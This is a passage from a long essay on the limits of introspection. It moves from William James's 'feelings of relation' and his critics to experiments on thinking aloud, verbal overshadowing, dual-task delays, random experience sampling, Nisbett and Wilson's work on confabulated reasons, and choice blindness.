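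James imagined an objector who says that both searches consist of the same bare effort, and that James makes them seem different by filling in names he hasn't yet recalled. James admitted that he could describe the difference only by borrowing the names. But he replied that a difference can exist without a label, and that feeling an absence is not the same as having no feeling.

Trying to recall a forgotten name is a stronger example than the others because the state can last a minute, which gives the person time to observe it. She can also describe what she feels before the name arrives, so she can't be inferring the feeling from the name. Psychologists have since confirmed that people in this state can often give the first letter of the missing word. Her rejection of wrong names is weaker evidence of a feeling, because a mechanism could reject them without feeling anything.

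James treated such gaps as "feelings of tendency", a separate group from the transitive states but also neglected. They show that people can be aware of where a thought is heading without having a word or an image for it. However, concluding that the same thing happens in the fraction of a second it takes to say "but" requires a further inference.

James argued that before a person speaks, she has a definite intention to say something, and that this intention includes hardly any words or images. If she dwells on it, words come and the intention disappears. She accepts the words that fit and rejects the ones that don't. Someone who asks for the salt when she wants the pepper often notices immediately, so something must have specified "pepper" before she spoke. But her brain might compare the word with what she meant without her awareness, so that she notices only that the word was wrong.

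The same doubt applies to another of his examples. People reading an unfamiliar page aloud usually stress the right words, and James concluded that they must have a sense of the sentence's form from the start. Yet he also remarked that a reader who can't understand four ideas in a book may still read it with delicate expression. So it is plausible that readers prepare the right stress without being aware of what is coming.

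James also argued from how the brain works. When he recites the alphabet, he said, the brain processes for *c* are still fading as he reaches *d*, and those for *e* have already begun. He took slips of the tongue as evidence, since people sometimes say part of a word before its turn. The brain is always changing, sometimes slowly and sometimes quickly. If slow changes bring conscious images, James asked, why shouldn't fast ones bring their own kind of consciousness?

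They might, but brains also regulate heart rate and digestion, and people are not aware of that. James's argument assumes that the brain changes behind a quick turn of thought are among the conscious ones, which his opponents denied. Klein shows in *Consciousness Is Motor* that James built his descriptions of experience around results from animal experiments and clinical observation. This gave him a check on introspection that earlier philosophers had lacked. But his theory of the brain may also have influenced his descriptions, so they cannot count as independent support for it.

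James's answers make it likely that people sometimes have a vague sense of where their thoughts are going, without any word or image. They do not show that a feeling accompanies every change of thought. He estimated that a good third of mental life consists of rapid anticipations of thoughts not yet put into words, but he had no way to measure this.

### Fringes, if-feelings and later criticism

James called the dim sense of relations that surrounds an image its fringe, and compared it to the overtones that make the same note sound different on a violin and a flute. The Dublin professor Thomas Maguire took the fringe to be a material that holds separate sensations together, and joked that one might as well build the universe out of oysters by plaiting their beards. James replied that Maguire had misunderstood him. He said the fringe was part of each thought, just as overtones are heard as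 part of a note, and not something added to join separate thoughts.

The most important element of a thought's fringe, according to James, is a feeling that the thought is going in the right or wrong direction. This feeling can mislead. James quotes a writer named Campbell on why nonsense so often escapes the notice of both writer and reader. Campbell answered that words people often use for connected things come to seem connected themselves. A reader may therefore be right that a paragraph felt as if it made sense, even though it made none.

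Ludwig Wittgenstein, who studied the *Principles* for at least a decade, asked whether there is a single "if-feeling" or several, since "if" may feel different in different sentences. He also argued that the meaning of the word could not be a feeling. Many readers think these remarks refute James, but Jackman argues in *Wittgenstein & James's "Stream of Thought"* that James never held the view they refute. James denied that anyone has exactly the same sensation of blue twice, so he would not have expected "if" to feel the same every time. He wanted to show that feelings of relation exist, not that they give words their meanings. Jackman also doubts that Wittgenstein attributed the theory to James.

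Wittgenstein's suggestion in the *Brown Book* may be more troubling for James. Jackman quotes Wittgenstein as agreeing that certain gestures often go with words such as "and" and "if", and that people have visual and muscular sensations from these gestures, though not every time they use the words. If the feeling of "but" is only a sensation of this kind, the man declining dinner may have felt a small movement of his hand or face, much like the bodily processes James found in chapter X. James would say that this movement was only the most noticeable part of what the man felt, but he could not point to the rest.

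Part of James's trouble comes from his theory of how people are aware of their own mental states. He held that no state is its own object while it is present. When the man says "but", he is aware of the obstacle to his dinner, and he can become aware of the feeling of "but" only through another mental state about it. Natsoulas (1996), in *The stream of consciousness*, calls this an appendage theory and criticises it. The alternative, *intrinsic theory*, resembles Brentano's view that a conscious act includes some awareness of itself. *The case for intrinsic theory V* draws arguments for this alternative from James's later book, *The Varieties of Religious Experience*. Intrinsic theory would give James an easier answer to his critics, because the man could be aware of the transition while it was happening. He would still have to describe it from memory, after his thoughts had moved on to the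 babysitter.

Some later researchers hope to get past this last difficulty. *On the possibility and reality of introspection* (2023) describes an optimistic view on which people experience most of their mental processes but do not always attend to them. On this view, researchers need to help people unfold what they experienced and reflect on it fully. According to the paper, they would also need new criteria for when to trust the results. Unfolding a faint memory, like catching James's snowflake, may change it. The person may add details that were not there, and the fuller description will not show which ones she added.

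The French philosopher Henri Bergson objected to the perchings instead. He said there are "flights in the resting places" because consciousness never stops moving. Other scholars have replied that Bergson misread James, who also described consciousness as a continuous stream. Dunham (2022) takes Bergson's side in *Flights in the resting places*, arguing that in 1890 James treated conscious life as a series of separate experiences, each produced whole by the brain and then replaced by another. For Bergson, past states melt into present ones. Dunham illustrates the difference with James's example of lemonade, which tastes quite unlike sweetness or sourness alone. Both men could agree that the taste is not made of two smaller tastes, but James thought the blending happened in the brain, while Bergson thought it happened in consciousness. Dunham says Bergson persuaded James to change his mind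 around 1906.

If Bergson was right, the man's picture of the dinner table also changes while he examines it. James's own principles suggest that people cannot contemplate an image without its changing, because he argued that no state ever returns exactly as it was and that thought only slows down at its resting places. A person may still describe a slowly changing image accurately enough for most purposes. But the difference between what introspection can and cannot reach then becomes a matter of degree, and James did not indicate how fast a thought must move before descriptions of it become useless.

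### First and foremost and always

Despite these difficulties, James told psychologists to rely on introspection "first and foremost and always". *Pragmatism and introspective psychology* (2006) counts him among the last major introspective psychologists before behaviourism took over. He thought Comte had trusted self-knowledge too little and Brentano too much. He concluded that introspection is "difficult and fallible", but only in the way that all observation is, because we may be wrong when we try to say what is before us. He thought the only safeguard was to keep learning about the thing observed, correcting earlier views with later ones until they formed a consistent system.

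James may not always have meant the same thing by "introspection". Araujo and de Souza (2016), in *… to rely on first and foremost and always*, conclude that he used two different types of introspection in his work up to 1890, and complain that historians often write as if there were only one.

His verdict is reasonable for the substantive parts of thought. It seems too mild for the transitive parts, because introspection stops them, whereas an astronomer does not stop a planet by looking at it. Observing them is more like the work of a biologist who has to kill and stain a cell to see its structure. She can still learn a lot about living cells this way, but she needs to know what the stain does to them. She can check this with another method that leaves the cell alive, but someone who only introspects has no second method for comparison.

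Agreement among introspectors cannot make up for what they all miss. James said that all schools were liable to overlook the transitive parts. Hume and Green disagreed about a great deal, but their followers could have agreed that there are no feelings of relation, and James would have thought them all wrong. He expected more from the new German laboratories, which still depended on introspective reports but reduced their uncertainty by collecting many of them and averaging. Averaging reduces error when people err in different directions. If everyone who stops at "but" notices only the sound of the word, a thousand reports will describe that sound precisely and still leave out the turn of thought.

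## Experiments on whether observing a thought changes it or misses part of it

Someone who stops at the word "but" to examine a thought cannot find out by introspection how the thought would have continued if left alone. An experimenter can get closer to an answer by asking one group to report their thinking during a task while another group does the task silently. If observing a thought disturbs it, the two groups should perform differently. James also believed that people's reports tend to leave out the passages between thoughts. Psychologists can test something like this when they know from timing or other measurements what happened in between.

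### Thinking aloud

Behaviourists distrusted what people said about their own thinking, even though their experiments relied on people to say "yes", "no" or the answer to a problem. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) complained that psychologists were condemning several very different kinds of report all as "introspection".

Ericsson and Simon's model starts with short-term memory, which holds the few things a person is attending to at any moment. They argued that people can report these things, and that reporting changes the course of thinking only if it calls for information the person would not otherwise have attended to. If a woman adding up three $19 meals is already saying "sixty, take off three" in her head, she only has to say it aloud, which they call Level 1. At Level 2, she is picturing the numbers on the bill and has to put the picture into words, which takes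 extra time but no new information. At Level 3, somebody asks why she rounded up, and she has to think about something she could have ignored while doing the sum. Level 3 also includes selective reports. For example, a driver who has to call out every hazard must keep checking whether what he notices counts as one.

In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total, that compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who worked silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and, even if real, would account for less than 0.1% of the variation in performance. But people who had to describe or explain their thinking performed better than the silent groups. Every kind of report made people slower.

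These results seem to count against Comte only if thinking aloud involves self-observation, and it may not. The woman who mutters "sixty, take off three" is attending to the prices, and the words are part of her calculation. When researchers do make people attend to their own thinking, by requiring them to explain it, performance tends to improve, presumably because people take more care over a step they have to justify. But the researchers are then no longer studying how people normally think. Thinking aloud could also change how people solve a problem without changing their scores, since there is more than one way to reach $57.

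Mendl and Dreisbach's *Introspection without execution* (July 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people switched unpredictably between judging numbers and judging letters. On a quarter of the trials, they also had to say whether the task had just changed. Afterwards, 21 of them said they had kept constant track of the task without being told to, for example by repeating its name in inner speech. They were right about the changes 83% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, but they took longer to respond to a number or letter (768 milliseconds on average, compared with 679). They had chosen to monitor themselves, so perhaps slower people are simply more inclined to do it. If the monitoring did slow them down, the effect was still far from the total breakdown that Comte's argument implies.

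### Faces, puzzles and jam

In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated writing task. Everyone then tried to pick him out of a photo line-up. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to identify him. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing.

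Later studies mostly found a smaller effect, so Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the work in 31 laboratories. Students watched the original 44-second video, then spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals. After 20 minutes on a crossword, they tried to pick out the robber from eight faces. Describing him lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points. One of the original experiments, which used a similar order of tasks, had found a drop of 22 points, but it tested so few people that the true figure could have been anywhere from 1 to 44.

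During the project, one laboratory noticed that the instructions had mistakenly reversed the order of the crossword and the description. Twenty-two laboratories ran the experiment again with the description just before the line-up, as in the first of the original experiments. This time the drop was 16 points, and every laboratory found a drop.

James believed that people could contemplate an image, such as a remembered face, without changing it. If describing a face damages the memory of it, he was too optimistic about these "resting places" of thought. But the memories may have been intact. The robber was in every line-up, so "not present" was always a wrong answer. Among people who answered wrongly, those who had described him were more likely to say "not present" and less likely to pick an innocent man. Writing the description may therefore have made people more cautious about choosing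 anyone. Alogna and colleagues suggest adding line-ups without the robber, where caution would lead to more correct answers.

Ericsson (2002) also objected that overshadowing experiments prescribe what people put into words, unlike free thinking aloud. In the replication, people had to describe all of the robber's facial features and keep going for the full five minutes. Someone who had noticed only his hair and jacket would have had to come up with a description of his nose and chin. On Ericsson's view, any harm comes from this extra work, so people who only voice what they remember should be unaffected.

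In 1993, Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks reported that people who thought aloud solved fewer insight problems but did no worse on problems that can be solved by step-by-step reasoning. Insight problems are puzzles whose answer tends to come all at once, such as how to turn a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three. The participants did not have to explain their thinking, so according to Ericsson and Simon, talking should only have slowed them down. Perhaps the thinking that leads to an insight is not in words, and talking interferes with it. But later studies of insight have had mixed results, and the near-zero average effect from 2011 suggests that any such harm is limited to a few kinds of problem.

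Explaining a preference can change it. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th in a consumer magazine. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the rest wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at university. Then they all rated the jams. The average correlation between a student's ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for those who wrote about their choice of subject but only 0.11 for those who analysed the jams. Wilson and Schooler thought that people who analyse a taste focus on whatever is easy to put into words, such as lumpiness, and then adjust how much they like it to match.

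A student can disagree with experts without being wrong about her own taste. But in a later experiment by Wilson and other colleagues, students who gave reasons before choosing a free poster were less happy with it a few weeks later than students who just chose. This suggests that giving reasons led them away from what they would go on to like. In either experiment, a student may accurately report the preference she has after analysing it, but that preference may differ from the one she had before anyone asked.

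### Looking back can also interfere

Mill's remedy, examining a thought from memory, avoids interrupting it, but experiments on faint images suggest that looking back can change what a person seems to have experienced. In *La temporalité du traitement conscient*, a lecture on the timing of conscious processing, Dehaene (2026) describes a series of these experiments that Claire Sergent began. A faint striped pattern appears on a screen for 50 milliseconds. After it vanishes, a signal draws the viewer's attention to where it was. People who get this late signal are better at saying which way the stripes were tilted, and they also report seeing the pattern more clearly. An independent group has repeated the result, and similar experiments with sounds have also worked.

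Dehaene proposes that the brain had registered the pattern unconsciously and the late signal made it conscious. If so, the question "What did you just see?" might do the same, and the person would sincerely report an experience that the question had produced. Alternatively, the person may have seen the pattern dimly, and the signal kept them from forgetting it. People would give the same reports in either case, so asking them cannot settle which explanation is right.

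### Checking reports against the clock

Ericsson and Simon also used their model to predict when reports will be accurate. People should be right about what they attended to if they are asked soon enough. They go wrong when they are asked about something they never attended to, because they have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon thought many of the errors that Nisbett and Wilson had collected were of this kind.

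Experimenters often make reports less reliable by waiting until the end of a long session and asking, "How did you do these tasks?" By then people have forgotten the individual trials, and practice may have made the task so automatic that there were few intermediate steps to notice. Such a general question also encourages people to give a theory of how they did the tasks. Ericsson and Simon preferred reports of particular episodes because these are harder to guess. Someone who agrees that she broke a problem into smaller goals may just find that plausible, but if she immediately names a goal that fits the problem and the rest of the evidence, she probably remembers it.

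Testing the model requires an independent way to tell what a person attended to. Otherwise its defenders can explain away any false report by saying that the information was never in short-term memory. In 1978, Hamilton and Sanford used response times as a check. They showed people two letters and timed how long they took to decide whether the letters were in alphabetical order. After each decision, people said how they had made it. Sometimes they said the answer just came to them. Other times they said they had recited part of the alphabet in their heads, such as "M, N, O, P, Q" when shown M and Q. People took longer on the trials where they reported reciting, and the more letters they reported, the longer they had taken.

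This is good evidence that people can report some of the steps by which they reach a judgment. In *Introspection during short-term memory scanning*, Reyes and Sackur note that researchers on self-monitoring have long assumed that people have access only to states that accompany a response, such as how confident they feel. The match could mislead, because a person who notices that she answered slowly might conclude that she must have been reciting. That inference would not easily explain how she could name the letters, though she could make up a plausible stretch between the two she was shown.

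On James's account, the recited letters are also the easiest part of thought to observe, because they are words. When the answer simply came, people had nothing to report about how it came. Even on the other trials, they didn't say how they got from one letter to the next.

### The delay that people overlook

People who try to do two quick tasks at once are usually slow on the second one. For example, a person might have to press one button to say whether a tone is high or low, and another to identify a letter. The standard explanation is that the brain can hear a tone and see a letter at the same time but can make only one decision at a time. Suppose each task alone takes 100 milliseconds for perception, 300 for the decision and 100 for the movement, and the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone.

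| Stage | Tone task | Letter task |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0–100 | 50–150 |
| Waiting | none | 150–400 |
| Decision | 100–400 | 400–700 |
| Movement | 400–500 | 700–800 |

The person takes 750 milliseconds to respond to the letter instead of the usual 500. In real experiments the delay can be as long as half a second. If the letter appears a second after the tone, the person has already decided about the tone, so there is no delay.

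Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008), in *Limits on introspection*, asked people after every trial how long they had taken to respond. With only one task, people's estimates closely followed their real response times. When comparing numbers, for example, they took longer if the numbers were close together, and their estimates were longer too. With two tasks, their estimates didn't include the delay at all. In the example above, the person would say she responded to the letter as quickly as she does when it comes a second later.

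Dehaene, who worked on that study, describes a follow-up in which people answered four questions after each trial. One was whether they had any free time between finishing the tone task and seeing the letter, or whether the letter appeared before they finished. People tended to think the letter appeared at the end of the tone task or later, although it had appeared well before. He still calls this a blind spot of consciousness. On his view, the letter is held in an unconscious store until the decision about the tone is over, so people become aware of it late and don't notice the delay.

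Bryce and Bratzke (2017), in *Are participants' reports of their own reaction times reliable?*, suspected that people might be bad at judging such short, overlapping intervals. They replayed the events of an earlier experiment to 16 new people who had no tasks to do. These people heard the tone, saw the symbol that had followed it, and felt a vibration in one hand or the other whenever the original participant had pressed a button. They then marked the length of each interval on a scale, as the original participants had. They too reported longer intervals when the tone and the symbol were further apart, although the intervals were actually shorter, so the rating scale itself was part of the problem.

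Bryce and Bratzke then tried an easier method, in which people rebuilt each trial by placing markers on a timeline. People who had only watched reproduced the delay correctly, but people who had done the tasks still could not. Doing the tasks therefore seems to hide the delay, even after allowing for the difficulty of the timing. But Dehaene's explanation requires people to place the arrival of the second stimulus especially late, and the timelines showed no sign of this.

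In six further experiments at the University of Tübingen, people missed the delay as usual in the three where the sound came first, but noticed it in the three where the picture came first. This was surprising because the order should not matter if consciousness can take in only one thing while a decision is under way. The researchers proposed an explanation based on memory. The buttons clicked, so a trial that began with a picture continued with a tone and two clicks, which people could remember as a rhythm. When the picture came between the sounds, there was no such rhythm to remember. Each experiment had only 16 participants, so the difference needs a larger test. The memory explanation may also be incomplete. *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period* reports a recent pair of experiments in which pictures delayed people's responses to later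 sounds, and people still had only limited awareness of the delays. However, some of those pictures required no response, which would have left a shorter rhythm or none.

Bratzke and Bryce, in *Introspection Is Not Always Blind to the Costs of Multitasking*, found that people's estimates reflect the extra time it takes to switch from one task to another. But Mendl and Dreisbach have cast doubt on how people make these estimates. In their second experiment, a red frame sometimes signaled that people should not respond, and they had to estimate how quickly they would have responded. They estimated that switching tasks would have slowed them by 78 milliseconds. When they did respond, they estimated that switching had slowed them by 59 milliseconds, but it had actually slowed them by 83.

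Participants made no response on the red-frame trials that they could have timed, so they were probably applying a general belief that switching is hard. A few people said they had imagined responding, but the effect did not seem to come from them. An outsider with the same belief could have made the same estimates, so the accuracy of the estimates is weak evidence of introspection. The same may be true of the accurate estimates in the single-task experiment by Corallo and colleagues, since anyone might guess that it takes longer to compare numbers that are close together. If so, people may miss the delay between two tasks partly because they have no ready theory that would lead them to expect it.

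The overlooked delay resembles James's transitive parts in that it lasts a fraction of a second and falls between two events that people can report. But James thought that people feel these transitions and then fail to catch them, and the experiments do not show that people feel anything during the delay. Psychologists who denied such feelings could say that people leave the delay out of their reports because they did not experience it. The experiments also measure how well people judge time, whereas James was interested in feelings of relation, such as the feeling of "but". To test his claim directly, a researcher would need to know that such a feeling had occurred without relying on anyone's report of it, and psychologists have no way to do that.

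### Interrupting people at random

Russell Hurlburt, an American psychologist, has worked since the 1970s on a way to catch thoughts before people start watching for them. Volunteers carry a beeper that sounds at random a handful of times during an ordinary day. At each beep, they write down what they were experiencing in the last moment before it. Within about a day, an interviewer goes through the notes with them and tries to separate what they experienced from their explanations and generalisations. They repeat the whole process over several days because most people need practice at describing a single moment.

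The method follows Ericsson and Simon's advice to ask about particular episodes soon after they happen. In 2008, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt reported that 30 students had been talking to themselves silently in about a quarter of their samples. In about a fifth, they had been thinking something definite without any words or images, such as wondering whether a friend would be driving. This fits James's view that people can know what they mean to say before they have any words for it.

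But those students could have had words in mind and lost them by the time they picked up a pencil. The notes depend on a memory a few seconds old, and the interview on one that may be a day old. Asking a volunteer whether a thought was in words may also lead her to decide on an answer when she had not noticed either way. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raised such objections in a 2007 book with Hurlburt, in which they interviewed a volunteer together and argued over how much of her account to believe. Hurlburt replied that careful questioning can avoid leading people, but the interviews alone cannot show that it has done so.

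The beep also still interrupts thought. If it sounds just as the man declining dinner says "but", his turn of thought will be over before he can react, and he may write down that he was picturing the babysitter, the resting place he reached next.

In 2016, Hurlburt and colleagues checked people's reports of their thoughts against their brain activity by sounding the beeper while five volunteers lay idle in a scanner. When the volunteers reported that they had been talking to themselves, the scans showed increased activity in a part of the brain that deals with hearing. When they silently said a word on request, activity increased instead in a frontal area that helps to produce speech. This difference gives some support to the volunteers' reports. It also suggests that inner speech produced on request is a poor guide to spontaneous inner speech, though five people are too few to be sure.

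## How well people know the causes of their own choices

Someone who accurately describes what she was thinking when a beeper sounded may not know why she was thinking it. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people don't know the causes of many of their judgments and choices. People often name the wrong influences, and outsiders who have only read about the situation tend to name the same ones. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying shared theories about why people do things rather than looking inward. Their paper is still the best-known case against introspection, though a large recent study suggests that people know more about the causes of some of their choices than it implies.

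### Influences that people do not mention

In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Each time they found a way, he asked for a different one. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past. People then typically found the answer within 45 seconds, but instead of mentioning the moving cord, they said things like "It just dawned on me," and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

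When Maier kept asking, just under a third of them mentioned the moving cord, but even they may have been guessing. Maier showed some people a useless hint first, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said the twirling had helped and the moving cord had not.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that the professor may have pictured monkeys and that the picture may have helped. But they counted it as an intermediate result of the thinking, not the thinking itself. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in a 1978 reply that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. Without a definition, a defender of the theory can classify anything a person reports correctly as a result.

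In a 1966 experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, people took a series of electric shocks of increasing strength. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill after being told it would cause a pounding heart, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. This group tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame these symptoms only on the shocks. When the experimenter asked why, a typical answer was that the person had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 people said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. The others typically found the explanation interesting and thought that many people would reason that way, but said they had not done so themselves.

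The researchers may have been wrong about how the pill worked, but the instructions about it caused the difference between the groups, and most people did not mention the pill in their explanations.

Nisbett and Wilson added several small studies of more ordinary judgments. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight pairs, learning the relevant pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost none mentioned them when asked to explain their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

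When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. But these students were not necessarily the ones who had been influenced. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for one, the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the number probably affected.

But the students' own explanations may have been partly right. If 20 students in 100 say "Tide" after learning the word pair and 10 in 100 say it without learning the pair, about half of the 20 would have said it anyway. Even for the rest, the pair may have prompted the answer only because their mothers used Tide. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people may often have been right to name some other influence as more important.

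### The stockings

In the best-known study, passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of the 52 people mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected their choice, virtually all of them denied it.

Popular accounts often add that people praised the silkiness or smoothness of the pair they chose. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* points out that the 1977 paper does not report the reasons people gave, so some may have said they picked at random. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish.

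Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a different problem in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested that people look at the stockings from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen the later ones. If so, a shopper might compare each pair with the last and keep the newer one when she cannot tell them apart. She would end up with the rightmost pair, but its position would not have been her reason for choosing it. She could truthfully deny that position had influenced her and still describe how she compared the stockings. Newell and Shanks argued that researchers testing awareness should promptly ask people about what actually went into the decision.

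*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) agrees with the philosophers who say that causes were never a proper target of introspection, but argues that the act of deciding is. On this view, our shopper can know by introspection that she hesitated between two pairs and then settled on one, even if she does not know what made her favour it. If so, the stocking study is not evidence against introspection, but she still cannot answer the question people usually ask, which is why she chose that pair.

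Ericsson and Simon's objection that researchers often ask too late is weaker here, because Nisbett and Wilson asked some of their questions within seconds. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people might do better if an experimenter told them in advance to watch their own thinking, or interrupted them while they were thinking. They claimed only that people don't have enough access to their own thinking to make their ordinary explanations reliable.

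### Why the outsiders matter

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by some means other than introspection. Bad explanations alone do not show this, because people might introspect inaccurately, so Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations with the guesses of outsiders.

Bibb Latané and John Darley found that the more people overhear what sounds like a seizure in another room, the less likely each of them is to help. The people they tested insisted that the presence of others had not affected them. Latané and Darley also described the experiments to other people, who likewise said that the presence of others would make no difference.

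Nisbett and Wilson found something similar with the word pairs. Outsiders who had only heard the study described rated how likely each pair was to prompt its answer. Their ratings tended to agree with the students' reports of which pairs had influenced them, but both the ratings and the reports were slightly negatively correlated with the pairs' real effects.

Since both groups did badly, their equal accuracy means little. The similarity of their errors suggested to Nisbett and Wilson that the students and the outsiders were relying on the same theory. Two pupils who fail a history test may both be guessing, but if they write down the same wrong dates, they probably studied from the same faulty book.

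People's explanations of their choices are sometimes right. To study these cases, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the applicant was described as attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each detail had affected each rating. People who never saw the file answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

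For each rating, the researchers correlated the readers' average reports with the outsiders' average guesses and with the real effects of the five details. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no match.

| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
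| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, but the outsiders were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Everyone knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent, so the readers did not have to look inward to say so. On the other ratings, where the influences were less obvious, both groups did badly.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore accepted a correct report as evidence of awareness only if it was more accurate than an outsider's guess. They applied this standard to studies in which stockbrokers had described, with some accuracy, how much weight they gave to different facts about a company. Brokers learn rules for weighing these facts in their training and could have recited them before looking at any stock. A fair test would check whether a broker's account of his own judgments predicts them better than his account of a colleague's judgments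 does.

### What one person could have noticed

Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson were asking people about something that those people could not observe. The measured effect of the spilled coffee was the difference between the average ratings of women who read about it and women who did not, and no woman read both versions. If the coffee made half the readers like the applicant more, because she seemed human, and the other half like her less by the same amount, the average effect would be zero. Every woman who correctly said that the coffee had influenced her would then seem to be wrong.

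Smith and Miller also reanalysed the data from the job study and found what they considered clear evidence that the women had some access to their own thinking. The original correlations were weak evidence against this because each compared averages for only five details. With five points, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. The very close match between readers and outsiders is harder to dismiss, although averaging over many people hides individual differences.

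Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that comparing participants' answers with outsiders' answers is a confounded test of whether participants have access to their own cognitive processes. If a woman introspects correctly that the grades impressed her, and an outsider guesses correctly that they would, their answers will match even though they reached them differently. Matching answers therefore don't show whether anyone introspected. They also thought that people in these experiments might have been responding to hints about what the researchers wanted to hear.

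If people describe themselves more accurately than outsiders do, they must know something the outsiders don't, but they need not have observed the causes of their choices. Nisbett and Wilson imagined a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspected that he would get this explanation from a general theory of why people enjoy parties, after quickly checking that his six worst enemies had not been present. An outsider who didn't know about the enemies would be less accurate, even though the man had not looked inward for the cause of his enjoyment.

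### Explaining what one did not choose

The group averages in these studies don't show which individuals were mistaken. Clearer cases come from patients with a divided brain, whose surgeons treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half controls the opposite hand and receives what the eyes see on the opposite side of centre. In most people the left half also controls speech.

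In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient, known as P.S., a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left a shovel. The left half of his brain had seen only the claw, but it had to explain both choices. P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

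Gazzaniga later proposed that everyone has an "interpreter" in the left half of the brain, which makes up explanations for behaviour that began elsewhere. P.S. did not seem to think he was guessing, so fluency and confidence are poor evidence that someone knows why he acted. His case is weaker evidence of how often other people confabulate, because surgeons had cut the route by which information about the snow would normally have reached the speaking half of his brain. With that route intact, he would probably have said that the shovel was for the snow.

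In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to study false explanations in people without brain damage. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the photograph across the table and asked the person to explain the choice. In 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a magician's trick with a hidden second card to give the person the face they had rejected.

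The researchers excluded two people who saw through the trick because the experimenter had fumbled it. The other 118 went through 354 switches and noticed only 46 (13%) at the time. The researchers then interviewed everyone, told them about the switches, and let those who said they had noticed something pick out the photographs they suspected. Counting these later reports, even from people who also picked wrong photographs, participants detected no more than 26% of the switches. They noticed more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, but did no better when the two faces were less alike.

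Before revealing the trick, the researchers described an experiment like this one to the people who had shown no suspicion. Of those who had missed every switch, 84% said they would have noticed the switches. The researchers called this "choice blindness blindness".

People explained the switched choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn. So at least some people who missed the switch still had access to something about their original choice.

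Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought no experimental programme had taken up. The method avoids the objection about group averages because it can show that a person is wrong about her own choice without looking at what other people chose. For example, a woman is wrong if she chose a blonde and says she did so for the dark hair.

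But the experimenter has also misled her about which face she chose. If she believes she picked the woman in the picture she is holding, dark hair may be a sensible guess about what attracted her. She may even think she is being asked what is attractive about this face, and answer correctly. The researchers suggested that people may also confabulate explanations of their real choices, because these sound so similar to explanations of choices they didn't make. That is possible, but the similarity doesn't prove it, because true and invented memories can also sound alike.

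Johansson and colleagues were sure that most people would have spotted the switches if asked to look for them. They defended their less demanding measure by arguing that people in everyday conversation are not on guard against a magician's tricks. Their experiment therefore shows only how little people check their choices when they have no reason to be suspicious.

In a French repetition of the experiment, *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013), an expert interviewer helped people describe some of their choices. With this help, people detected the switch 80% of the time. The researchers agreed that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but concluded that the right kind of mental effort can make people aware of it.

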